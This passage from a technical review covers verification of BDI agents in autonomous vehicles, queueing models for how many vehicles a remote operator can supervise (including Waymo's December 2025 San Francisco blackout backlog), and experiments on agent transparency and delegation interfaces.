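Archibald and colleagues give each task an identifier and one of four statuses. A task is *pending* before the agent deals with it, *active* while the agent works on it, and a *success* or a *failure* once it ends.

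They also add a progress estimate. Before the program runs, the software lists every route through the agent's plans and counts the elements in each one, including the triggering event and the choice of plan. In their example, event e1 has two possible plans. Plan P1 has actions a1 and a2, and plan P2 has actions a3, a4 and a5.

| Current position | Full route | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| e1, P1, a1 | e1, P1, a1, a2 | 3/4 = 75% |
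| After a1 fails: e1, P2 | e1, P2, a3, a4, a5 | 2/5 = 40% |

The drop from 75% to 40% is correct, because the agent has started again with a longer plan. But an operator who sees only the percentage might mistake the drop for a display fault, so the screen should also show that the first plan failed.

A more serious weakness is that the estimate counts steps, which can take very different lengths of time. The van's route for passing the tree has ten elements: lane blocked, Pass, stop, get approval, Ask, send images, wait, check for traffic, drive round, and return to lane. The van could send its images within ten seconds, bringing the display to 60%, and the display could then stay there for three minutes while the van waits. If no answer comes, the agent switches to Detour. The Detour route has five elements, so the estimate falls to 40%, even if almost all of the driving is still to come.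 Archibald and colleagues accept that a realistic estimate would need information about how long actions take.

Their third addition is a set of rules that create a new task when the agent comes to believe something. In AgentSpeak, a widely used BDI language, a change in belief produces one event, but with these rules it can produce several, so a breakdown could prompt one message to the operator and another to the depot. Designers can change the rules without rewriting the agent's other plans.

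Archibald and colleagues tried all this on a small program for an uncrewed aircraft that retrieves objects. The program has three plans for flying out and collecting the object, each by a different path. If a sensor fails, the aircraft returns to base. If the engine fails, it lands and parks, and the belief "parked" triggers a task that sends its coordinates to a human teammate. The resulting model has 44 states and 44 transitions between them, and these properties held:

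- While the agent is working on a task, the status is never *pending*.
- If the agent completes its plan, the status eventually becomes *success* and not *failure*.
- If the agent is stuck partway through, the status eventually becomes *failure*.
- There is always a path on which the progress estimate matches the correct value for each step.
- If the agent believes it has parked, it eventually takes on the task of sending its coordinates.

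The fourth property does not require a match on every path, so it is weaker than it may look. The last property covers the agent's decision to send the coordinates, but not whether they arrive.

The word "success" could also mislead an operator. The agent's plans for handling the retrieval request include returning to base and parking, and the status depends only on whether the agent completes its plan. These rules imply that an aircraft that has parked with a dead engine would show the retrieval as a success, even though nobody has retrieved the object. The display would be more useful if "success" also required the agent to believe that it had collected the object.

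### Platoons, junctions and the rules of the air

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) checked the agent of a vehicle that joins a *platoon*, a line of vehicles travelling close together behind a leader with a professional driver. To join in the middle, the vehicle asks the leader, which has another vehicle open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader agrees, the joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control then closes the distance to the vehicle in front, and automatic steering starts when that distance is less than 20 metres.

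Formal verification showed that the agent never starts the lane-change step without the leader's agreement. The agent switches on automatic steering only if it believes the vehicle is close enough, and switches off automatic speed control only with permission to leave. The verification took about 12 hours. The proof does not cover the driver, who could still pull across before the leader agrees.

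AJPF cannot handle timing and was too slow to check a whole platoon, so Kamali and colleagues hand-built a simpler model of a leader and three other vehicles and checked its timing with another tool, Uppaal. The check took less than three seconds. In this model, joining the platoon takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving it takes 30 to 50. They also proved that the AJPF and Uppaal results can be combined, provided that each simplified part allows everything the real part can do.

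They had to leave out the procedures for slow or lost communication, because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. Those procedures would matter a good deal to a driver who suddenly had to take over. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) extended this division of the problem to the spatial side of platooning.

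In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) encoded three of the 14 rules for junctions in the UK Highway Code. The three rules cover watching for other road users, stopping at stop signs and giving way. All 30 properties they checked held. For example, the agent enters the junction only if it believes there is a safe gap and no road user in the way.

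In this study, Alves and colleagues represented the road as a nine-by-nine grid and did not model speed, steering or collision avoidance. The Highway Code requires a "safe gap" but does not specify its size, and the program only receives a report that a gap exists. The researchers also had to choose their own time limits for actions such as waiting. The proof therefore shows that the agent follows their version of the rules, and an expert in traffic law would have to judge whether that version is right.

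*Mind the Gaps* (2025) addresses this problem by writing junction rules in a form that people and software can read. In its version of the stop-sign rule, the vehicle stops, then requests permission from the rule system to enter. But most of the other rules describe how a good driver should behave in terms that are harder to make precise.

Aircraft pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked a basic control system against selected parts of the UK's Rules of the Air. The later *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* combined model checking with flight simulation and gave 23 example properties. The regulations run to about 15,000 words, and some passages have more than one reasonable reading. *Specifying Autonomous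 System Behaviour* (2023) concludes that formalising all of them would not be practical.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) treats checking an agent against the Rules of the Air as necessary but not sufficient, just as knowing the rules is only one of many tests a human pilot must pass.

### Handing control to a person

These checks either leave the person out or reduce them to something very simple:

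| Agent | How the check represents the person |
|---|---|
| Cruise control (Dennis and colleagues) | Two pedal signals, in any combination |
| Platoon (Kamali and colleagues) | A lane change that takes 15 to 25 seconds, or is late |
| Road junction (Alves and colleagues) | No driver or operator |
| Object retrieval (Archibald and colleagues) | The recipient of a message, outside the model |

A simple model of the driver can still be useful if it is pessimistic. If the driver in the model can do anything at any moment, a proof of safety does not depend on the real driver being sensible or awake. The platoon model is less pessimistic. If the driver is late, the leader stops waiting and tells the vehicle behind to close the gap. A slow driver might be moving into the gap then, and the distance control, which Kamali and colleagues left to other methods, would have to prevent a collision.

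Leaving the platoon is a real handover, since the agent switches speed and steering to manual. The agent has to open a gap and get the leader's permission first, but none of the properties that Kamali and colleagues list requires it to confirm that the driver is ready. For a Level 3 car, an obvious rule to add would be:

□(agent releases the steering → agent believes the driver is holding the wheel)

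This is too weak. A driver could take the wheel, wait for the agent to release it, and then let go to pick up a phone. The car has obeyed the rule, but nobody is steering. A better rule covers the whole period:

□(agent is steering, or believes the driver is holding the wheel)

If the model allows the driver to let go at any time, a checker will reject a program that does not take the steering back. The handover also needs a liveness property:

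□(takeover request → ◇(agent believes the driver is in control, or that the car has stopped safely))

If the driver may never respond, this property holds only if the agent has a plan for reaching a minimal risk condition by itself. So model checking can show whether a design copes with an absent driver. It is much less informative about a driver who is holding the wheel but has not yet understood the traffic, because a torque sensor gives the same reading for an alert driver and a confused one.

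### Why "eventually" is not soon enough

In temporal logic, ◇ means "eventually" and sets no deadline, so a van that reports a cyclist an hour late still meets a reporting requirement written with ◇. The method that Kamali and colleagues used can set time limits on messages and manoeuvres, but it treats the agent's reasoning as instantaneous. It also excludes requirements that combine time with belief, such as "within two seconds, the agent believes that the lane is blocked", even though an operator would often want such a guarantee.

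Ordinary BDI programs cannot guarantee that tasks finish on time. Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues explain in *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022) that frameworks such as JACK let a programmer schedule a task for a particular time, but the agent ignores time when it chooses its goals and plans. It can therefore take on more work than its processor can finish, and everything slows down.

For example, suppose that in every 100 milliseconds the van's processor uses 40 to detect objects, 30 to follow the path and 20 to send video, which leaves 10 free. If the operator asks for a second camera view that takes another 20, the total is 110, so some task will finish late. An ordinary BDI agent may accept the request anyway because the plan's context condition, "second camera working", is true.

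Traldi and colleagues divide the agent into three layers to prevent this. In the top layer, each goal has a deadline and a priority, and the agent selects a plan that should meet the deadline. If its library has no such plan, a planning program tries to create one. The middle layer checks whether the processor can run the plan alongside its current work, and sends the problem back to the top layer if it cannot. The bottom layer runs the individual tasks, for example in order of deadline.

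A test of the design used a video game in which robots collect resources. In one run, the planner produced a two-robot plan that met every deadline and would take 600 units of game time. The middle layer then found that the fourth step needed more computing capacity than was available, so the agent could not carry out the plan. A conventional agent might have discovered the overload only after starting the plan.

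However, their calculations leave out the time the agent spends searching for plans and running its reasoning cycle, which is part of the delay an operator would experience. The software also responds to outside events only after finishing all the tasks it has already scheduled, which Traldi and colleagues attribute to the simulator they built on. In a van, a "stop" command would have to wait for those tasks to finish, so an emergency stop would need a separate route to the brakes.

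### From a correct report to an informed operator

Suppose engineers have proved that the van reports every cyclist its agent believes is there. The camera software detects 98% of cyclists, 99% of the reports reach the control centre in time, and the operator notices 80% of those. The operator then learns of 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 78% of cyclists. A programming error that lost 2% of reports would reduce this to 76%, so ruling it out prevents a drop of about two percentage points. Raising the share of reports the operator notices from 80% to 90% would add almost ten percentage points.

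These figures are invented. A proof is much more useful when the error it rules out would affect every van at once. Rules like those of Archibald and colleagues make it easy to add alerts, and a model checker can confirm that the agent raises every one, but not that someone watching ten vans will read or understand them. In Mercier and colleagues' battery-fault experiment, most participants misunderstood a correct display.

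## Models of how many vehicles one operator can supervise

An operator supervising ten vans may miss an alert from one while dealing with another. The number of vans one operator can supervise depends on how often each needs help, how long the help takes, and whether the vans tend to need help at the same time. The simplest models ignore this last factor.

### Neglect time and fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from the fact that a robot left alone eventually reaches an obstacle, drifts off course or runs out of instructions. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT), which they call interaction effort, is how long the person needs to get it working properly again, including time spent looking and thinking.

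Each vehicle goes through a cycle of length NT + IT, and takes up IT of the operator's time in each cycle. The number of identical vehicles that one operator can keep going is the *fan-out*:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a van drives for 18 minutes between problems (its neglect time) and each problem takes the operator 2 minutes, the fan-out, or number of vans one operator can supervise, is 18/2 + 1 = 10. The operator helps each van in turn while the other nine drive, and the first needs help again just as the tenth starts moving. In remote driving, neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is close to 1.

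Neglect time and interaction time depend on the operator and the conditions as well as the vehicle. Neglect time is shorter when there are more obstacles, or when the operator distrusts the robot and steps in early. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. Interaction time tends to rise with the number of vehicles, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If better software doubled the van's neglect time to 36 minutes, the formula would give a fan-out of 19. If keeping track of so many vans also raised interaction time to 3 minutes, the fan-out would be only 13.

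Researchers can also measure fan-out directly by giving someone more robots than they can handle and counting how many are working on average. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then solve the equation for interaction effort. This is useful because nobody can see when an operator starts thinking about a particular robot.

### Time that vehicles spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the ten vans take turns perfectly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle waits for attention (WT):

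FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Part of this waiting time is queueing time, when the operator is busy with another vehicle. The rest is the time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help, which they attribute to a loss of situation awareness. If the van typically queues for 1 minute and goes unnoticed for 3, its fan-out falls from 10 to 18/(2 + 4) + 1 = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Delays from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, and delays from queueing averaged 35. In the busier of two test sessions, including the delays lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on which version of the planning software the operator used. The reduction was 36% with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.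 Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The experiment also could not separate the time an operator needs to reorient after switching to another vehicle, which the formula counts as part of interaction time.

Adding queueing time to the denominator is odd because, while one van queues, the operator is working on another, and the formula already includes that work. The waits also depend on the number of vehicles, which the formula is supposed to predict. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as a more cautious upper limit, not an accurate forecast.

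### A pool of operators as a queue

A robotaxi that sends a request removes much of the unnoticed time, provided its software recognises that it needs help. What remains is mostly queueing. If any free operator can take the next request, the control centre works like a call centre, and the same mathematics applies:

- The *arrival rate*, λ, is the number of requests per minute from the whole fleet.
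- The *handling time*, h, is the average number of minutes an operator spends on a request.
- The *load*, A = λ × h, is the average number of operators who are busy.
- *Utilisation* is A/N, where N is the number of operators on duty.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. It gives the probability that a request has to wait:

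P(wait) = X / (Σ Aᵏ/k! + X), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A) and the sum runs from k = 0 to N − 1

The average wait, counting requests answered immediately as zero, is P(wait) × h/(N − A). It rises sharply as the load, A, approaches the number of operators, N.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 operators were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The request rates in the table below and the one-minute handling time are invented, and the calculation assumes that all 3,000 cars are on the road.

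| Requests per car per hour (invented) | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 71% | 0.5% | 0.01 seconds |
| 1.20 | 86% | 15% | 0.9 seconds |
| 1.30 | 93% | 44% | 5 seconds |
| 1.36 | 97% | 74% | 22 seconds |
| 1.38 | 99% | 86% | 52 seconds |
| 1.40 | 100% | All | Grows without limit |

Going from 1.00 to 1.20 requests an hour adds less than a second to the average wait, but going from 1.36 to 1.38 adds half a minute. Requests come in random clusters, and 20 spare operators can absorb most of them. With one spare operator, the backlog from one cluster is still there when the next arrives.

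The last row is also the fan-out limit. A car that needs one minute of help in every hour has a fan-out of 60, so 70 operators could in theory serve 4,200 cars, but only if they worked without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation. That threshold would lower the limit to 2,940 cars, even though hardly any request has to wait at that point.

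According to Waymo, its operators answer requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. The ratio of about 43 cars per operator (3,000 divided by 70) is therefore not the number of cars each person watches. In the first row of the table, 50 cars are getting help at a typical moment and nobody is watching the other 2,950. Sharing requests among all the operators also greatly shortens the wait. If each operator were responsible for a fixed group of 43 cars, with the same request rate, the average wait would be about two and a half minutes, because cars would queue for their own operator while other operators sat idle.

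### When requests arrive together

The Erlang formula assumes that requests for help are independent, so one car's request does not make another's more likely. This is reasonable when requests are caused by plastic bags or double-parked vans, but not when they are caused by a snowstorm or a fleet-wide software fault.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models requests that arrive in batches. The batches come mainly from a design in which software simulates many possible futures for one car in difficulty and sends each to a different operator, but the mathematics also applies when many cars request help at once. In a simple version with unlimited operators, the average number of busy operators is nλ/μ and the variance is n(n + 1)λ/(2μ), where n is the batch size, λ is now the number of batches per minute, and μ is the number of requests one operator can handle per minute.

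In the earlier example, an average of 50 operators are busy at once. If requests arrive singly, the standard deviation is about 7, so a centre needs about 64 operators to keep two standard deviations in reserve. If the same requests arrive in batches of 20, the average is still 50, but the standard deviation is about 23 and the centre needs about 96 operators. The 70 operators who could easily handle independent requests would often be too few.

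Daw and colleagues found that doubling the size of the batches doubles the number of operators needed, whereas doubling their frequency less than doubles it. A planner who treats batches as a higher arrival rate will therefore always hire too few people. In their estimates, the Los Angeles area has more than twice as much driving as Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times as many operators.

Goodall describes an extreme case in which a lockdown stops every automated vehicle in Boston and all of them need a remote driver, which would produce 147,000 requests in one city. By comparison, an earlier estimate, from 2020, was that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours.

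### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that the resulting delays added to congestion.

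According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

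Hours of normal service followed by a sudden backlog would be expected when a queue reaches its capacity. Waymo's accounts don't include the number of requests or the waiting times, so this can't be checked against the Erlang formula. As a hypothetical example, suppose the 70 operators can each handle one request a minute and are handling their usual 50 requests a minute when 400 more cars ask for help at once. They can handle only 20 extra requests a minute, so clearing the backlog takes 20 minutes, or 40 if each of the extra requests takes two minutes to handle.

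The delays also affected people outside the company. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because refusing new passengers does not move cars that are already stuck.

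Robotaxis also blocked one another, as shown in images cited by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS). To clear such a jam, operators may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each request as a separate case. Answering a request may then not free the car that sent it, and a car that is still waiting may cause the next request.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems largely right, because each car waited for a response as designed, but the rule for when to request confirmation is also part of the design. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

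Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at a March 2026 hearing Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most important problems first.

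Reducing the number of requests is likely to help most, since it prevents the backlog from forming. However, cars will then cross more junctions where the traffic lights are out without consulting an operator. The change also only addresses power cuts, and an earthquake could produce a burst of quite different requests.

### Ratios in practice

Published ratios of operators to vehicles differ widely, mainly because the operators do different jobs. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation*, a 2023 study of freight transport, operators drive the vehicles remotely. With 0.6 operators per vehicle, the simulated vehicles completed every tour with almost no queueing. Fewer operators than vehicles were needed because an operator could drive another vehicle in the gaps between trips.

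| Case | Operators and vehicles | What the operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Freight simulation | 6 operators for 10 vehicles | Drive remotely |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 1 on duty for about 43 vehicles in the fleet | Answer requests |
| Goodall's estimate for all US driving | 1 employed for about 600 vehicles on the road | Give five minutes' help per 397 hours of driving |

Goodall's figure is the least useful guide to current robotaxis. It counts everyone employed, not only those on duty, and its request rate is based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged from automated driving in California in 2018. Routine questions, such as whether to cross an intersection when the traffic light is out, could be far more frequent than those disengagements.

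Companies do not always disclose their ratios. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles, although it had published both numbers two weeks earlier. It also would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no ratio when a US senator asked for its policies on the subject. It answered that a truck must remain safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. This sensible requirement makes the ratio less important for the truck's own safety, although a vehicle that has stopped safely can still block an ambulance.

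As of 2024, according to Goodall, no jurisdiction required one remote operator per vehicle. Missy Cummings, co-author of the formula with waiting times, told Insurance Journal after the power cut that it showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation. A minimum ratio of operators to vehicles would be easy to check but would guarantee little about waiting times. In the invented example, 70 operators supervising 3,000 cars produce almost no waiting when each car makes one request an hour, but the queue grows without limit at 1.4 requests. A limit on response times would be closer to what matters on the road, especially if companies had to show they could meet it when hundreds of cars ask for help at once.

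## Experiments with operators who supervise several unmanned vehicles

Fan-out formulas estimate how many vehicles an operator can attend to in time, but they don't account for bad decisions. An operator who responds within seconds to a van stopped at a fallen tree can still approve an unsafe plan for getting past it. Experiments with simulated vehicles can measure such mistakes because the experimenter knows which of the agent's plans are bad. Most of these experiments vary either what the agent shows the operator or who makes the decision.

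### Three levels of transparency

*Transparency* is the information an agent gives about its state, its reasons and its expected results, in a form the operator can use. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model that divides this information into three levels. They based it on *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. The model also draws on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, as *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) explains.

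| Level | What the display shows | Example for the van at the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and plan | The path round the tree, drawn on the map |
| 2 | The reasons for the plan, and the constraints on it | The tree cannot move, the other lane is free, and the detour takes 25 minutes |
| 3 | Predicted results, the chance of success, and uncertainty | The van will spend 15 seconds in the other lane, and its view round the bend ends after 60 metres |

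Level 1 mainly provides observability, and Level 3 mainly provides predictability. A BDI agent already stores much of what Level 1 requires, but Level 3 takes extra work because a list of intentions doesn't include the side effects of carrying them out. The original model did not cover directability, but the 2018 version adds communication from the operator to the agent. An operator who sees that a plan depends on an unimportant constraint can then tell the agent to ignore that constraint.

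The levels can be presented separately. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the plan and its predicted result. Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that nobody had tested this.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model. College students defended a simulated military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. For each of 24 missions, the agent offered two plans with different vehicles and routes, and recommended Plan A. Participants also received messages about matters such as the commander's wishes. In three of every eight missions, this outside information made Plan B the better choice.

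Each participant completed eight missions at each level of transparency. The lowest level showed only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, as text and as a wheel-shaped chart with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level added information about uncertainty, such as a note that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown.

The acceptance and rejection rates below come from Bhaskara's review. The last column combines them, given that five of every eight recommendations were right.

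| Information shown | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Accepting Plan A every time would have been right in 62.5% of missions, and participants who saw only the plans did little better. Seeing the reasons for a plan helped participants both accept good advice and reject bad advice, while seeing information about uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad advice. Rejecting bad advice is the more important skill if a bad plan can hurt someone.

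Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time as the agent became more transparent. Participants trusted its recommendations more at the highest level of transparency than at the lowest. Their trust in how it analysed information did not change, which makes sense because the supporting information was always accurate.

The agent in this experiment was wrong far more often than anyone would accept in a real vehicle. With a better agent, the same operators could do more harm than good. With the highest level of information, they rejected 11% of good plans and 81% of bad ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, these operators do better than automatic acceptance only when the agent is wrong more than 12% of the time (0.11/(0.11 + 0.81) ≈ 0.12). With only Level 1 information, the threshold is 30%.

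A reliable van may still need supervision, because rejecting a good plan may waste a few minutes, while accepting a bad one may cause a crash. If accepting a bad plan is 100 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the threshold at the highest level falls to about 0.14%. If the agent were nearly always right, operators would probably reject good advice less often, but they might also stop checking the agent's advice.

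### Where more information did not help

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a redesigned display. They compared showing reasons alone, reasons with predictions, and reasons with both predictions and uncertainty. Participants again performed best with the most information, and their workload did not rise, but they took longer to respond. If the extra reading added 10 seconds to a one-minute request, the centre in the earlier example, with 70 operators and 3,000 cars, could handle 1.2 requests per car an hour instead of 1.4.

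Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) report in *Humans and Autonomy* that showing uncertainty significantly raised trust in the first experiment but not in the second. Bhaskara adds that the version with uncertainty received the lowest usability scores, but Stowers and colleagues did not report whether that difference was statistically significant.

Selkowitz and colleagues used a different task, in which participants monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Whenever the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about what it was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display showed both reasons and predictions than when it showed only reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain. Differences between the displays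 accounted for only about 6% of the variation in understanding and 10% of the variation in trust.

Predictions can make decisions worse. In a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, trying to save fuel and battery power. They used less fuel when the display explained the recommended routes. When a bar graph also showed the predicted effect of each choice on the total, they used more fuel than with the explanation alone. Participants who saw explanations also spent longer at each checkpoint.

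A more recent experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), separates the effect of an agent's reasons from that of its stated confidence. 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles with advice from an agent. Transparency was low in half of each student's missions and high in the other half. For 67 of the students, the agent labelled itself "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Higher transparency made decisions more accurate and faster, lowered workload and raised trust. The confidence labels had no overall effect.

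When the agent was labelled only "somewhat confident", the students rejected more bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice and took longer. The label made them more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad. Showing uncertainty may have worked better for Mercado and colleagues because an operator can check a warning about fog and speed, but not the label "somewhat confident". On a van's display, "view blocked beyond 60 metres" should therefore be more useful than "82% confident".

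On balance, the evidence for showing operators an agent's reasons is stronger than the evidence for showing its predictions or uncertainty. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found that people do better when an agent gives reasons for its proposals, generally without extra workload if the display is well designed. The average gain is moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) used an estimate from earlier studies of unmanned-vehicle tasks that greater transparency improves accuracy by 0.43 standard deviations.

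### An agent between the operator and the vehicles

Showing all three levels for ten vehicles at once would give the operator too much information. RoboLeader, a research agent from the US Army Research Laboratory, reduces the load by monitoring the other robots, reporting to the operator and suggesting a new plan when something unexpected happens. This could raise fan-out, but an error by the supervising agent can also affect every vehicle at once.

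In a series of simulator studies, RoboLeader reduced operators' perceived workload and improved their performance. But when it was highly autonomous, operators tended to accept its suggestions too readily. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether explanations would counter this complacency. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles, one manned and two unmanned, while watching for threats around their own vehicle. RoboLeader sometimes recommended changing the route, and about a third of its recommendations were wrong.

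There were three versions of its message. One gave only the recommendation. Another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The last also gave the age of the information, such as one hour. In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative:

- With a reason, they accepted fewer bad recommendations and chose better routes, without a rise in workload.
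- With a reason and its age, the benefit disappeared, and they did about as badly as those who had no reason at all.

The longer message may have caused trouble because an hour-old report of fog is ambiguous. The fog could have cleared or become worse, and participants had no way to find out. An operator who learns that a van's map of roadworks is a day old faces the same problem unless they can request a new image. Too much information is a less likely explanation, since the longer message added only a few words.

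Participants who received only a reason made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest trust scores and rated it as less usable. A company that chose the message with the best ratings would have chosen one that led to worse decisions. Trust scores are therefore a poor measure of a display unless the experimenter also knows when trust was justified.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's explanations made little difference to complacency. Personal differences mattered more. Among people who received explanations, those whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency towards complacency performed better than those with a high tendency. The small effect of the explanations suggests that an independent view of the situation can partly replace them. For the van at the tree, a clear live video of the bend may be more useful than a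 better explanation of why the agent classified the lane as free.

Earlier RoboLeader studies also found differences linked to operators' gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence that they could control their attention. Barnes and colleagues conclude that training and displays should suit each operator. A control centre could do this without a sophisticated model of each person. For example, it could let operators practise on recorded requests and give more practice to those who accept too many bad plans.

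### Automation that switches itself on

In *adaptive automation*, the software decides when the agent should do more of the work, based on signs that the operator is overloaded or that an emergency has begun. Barnes and colleagues explain that the operator keeps ultimate control by agreeing to the rules before the mission. In missile defence, for example, one transfer-of-control strategy gives the operator a very short time to override the automation before the defences act automatically.

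Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested adaptive automation on a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants had to identify targets from aircraft, plan routes for ground vehicles, answer messages and notice changes on a map. They did all four tasks by hand, had software identify the targets throughout, or had it do so only when they began to miss changes on the map.

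Adaptive and constant automation both improved situation awareness and change detection, and reduced workload. Adaptive automation reduced workload and improved change detection more than constant automation did. Timing the help to the operator's needs seems to have been more useful than providing it all the time.

The method depends on a reliable sign of overload. Missed map changes may mean the operator has too much to do, but they may also mean the operator is bored or looking at the wrong screen. When the software takes over a task, the operator also has to start supervising the software, just when they have the least attention to spare. Automating target recognition is fairly harmless because the operator can check the result later. But if the software gave ten vans permission to cross solid lines whenever the operator fell behind, it would remove a safety check at the busiest moment.

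### Calling a play

Delegation interfaces let the operator decide when to delegate. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) took the idea from sports teams, in which a captain can call a *play* and each player knows what to do. In a vehicle interface, a play is a ready-made plan for a common situation. The operator selects one, can add conditions, and leaves the details to the agents. Calling a play resembles open delegation, but the play also limits how the agents may reach the result.

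Parasuraman, Miller and others tested a simple play-based interface in RoboFlag, a game in which participants supervised up to eight simulated robots trying to capture an opponent's flag. Participants could direct the robots with plays, by setting waypoints one at a time, or with both. They generally did better with both than with either alone. Plays save time when they fit the situation, and waypoints let the operator respond to opponent behavior that the designers did not anticipate.

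A US defence project called IMPACT applied the idea to a larger simulation of base defence, the kind of mission that Mercado and colleagues simplified for their experiment. The operator could call a play, such as checking a suspicious boat. One agent then chose the vehicles and sensors, another planned the routes, and a third monitored the vehicles' progress. The operator could adjust the plan or choose another before any vehicle moved, and either the operator or the monitoring agent could restart the process when conditions changed.

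For delivery vans, a play such as "pull over and wait" could cover every van in a storm area with one instruction. Waymo's software for marking a region as having a blackout is similar, since one entry changes the behavior of many cars. However, a play called for the wrong district could stop dozens of vans, whereas a wrong waypoint affects only one. The display should therefore show which vehicles a play will affect before the operator confirms it, and a "cancel" command should reach all of them.

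People may want to stay involved even when an agent could decide alone. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, studied morally sensitive decisions in simulated firefighting. The findings suggest that participants preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. Each team had one person and one agent, so it is unclear whether an operator with ten vehicles would want the same involvement, since staying involved in one decision would mean delaying another.

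### A software pilot in a human crew

In most of these experiments, the person commanded and the agents carried out the plan, but in the synthetic-teammate experiments, the agent was one of three specialists who needed information from one another. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) studied crews that flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the aircraft and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by text message.

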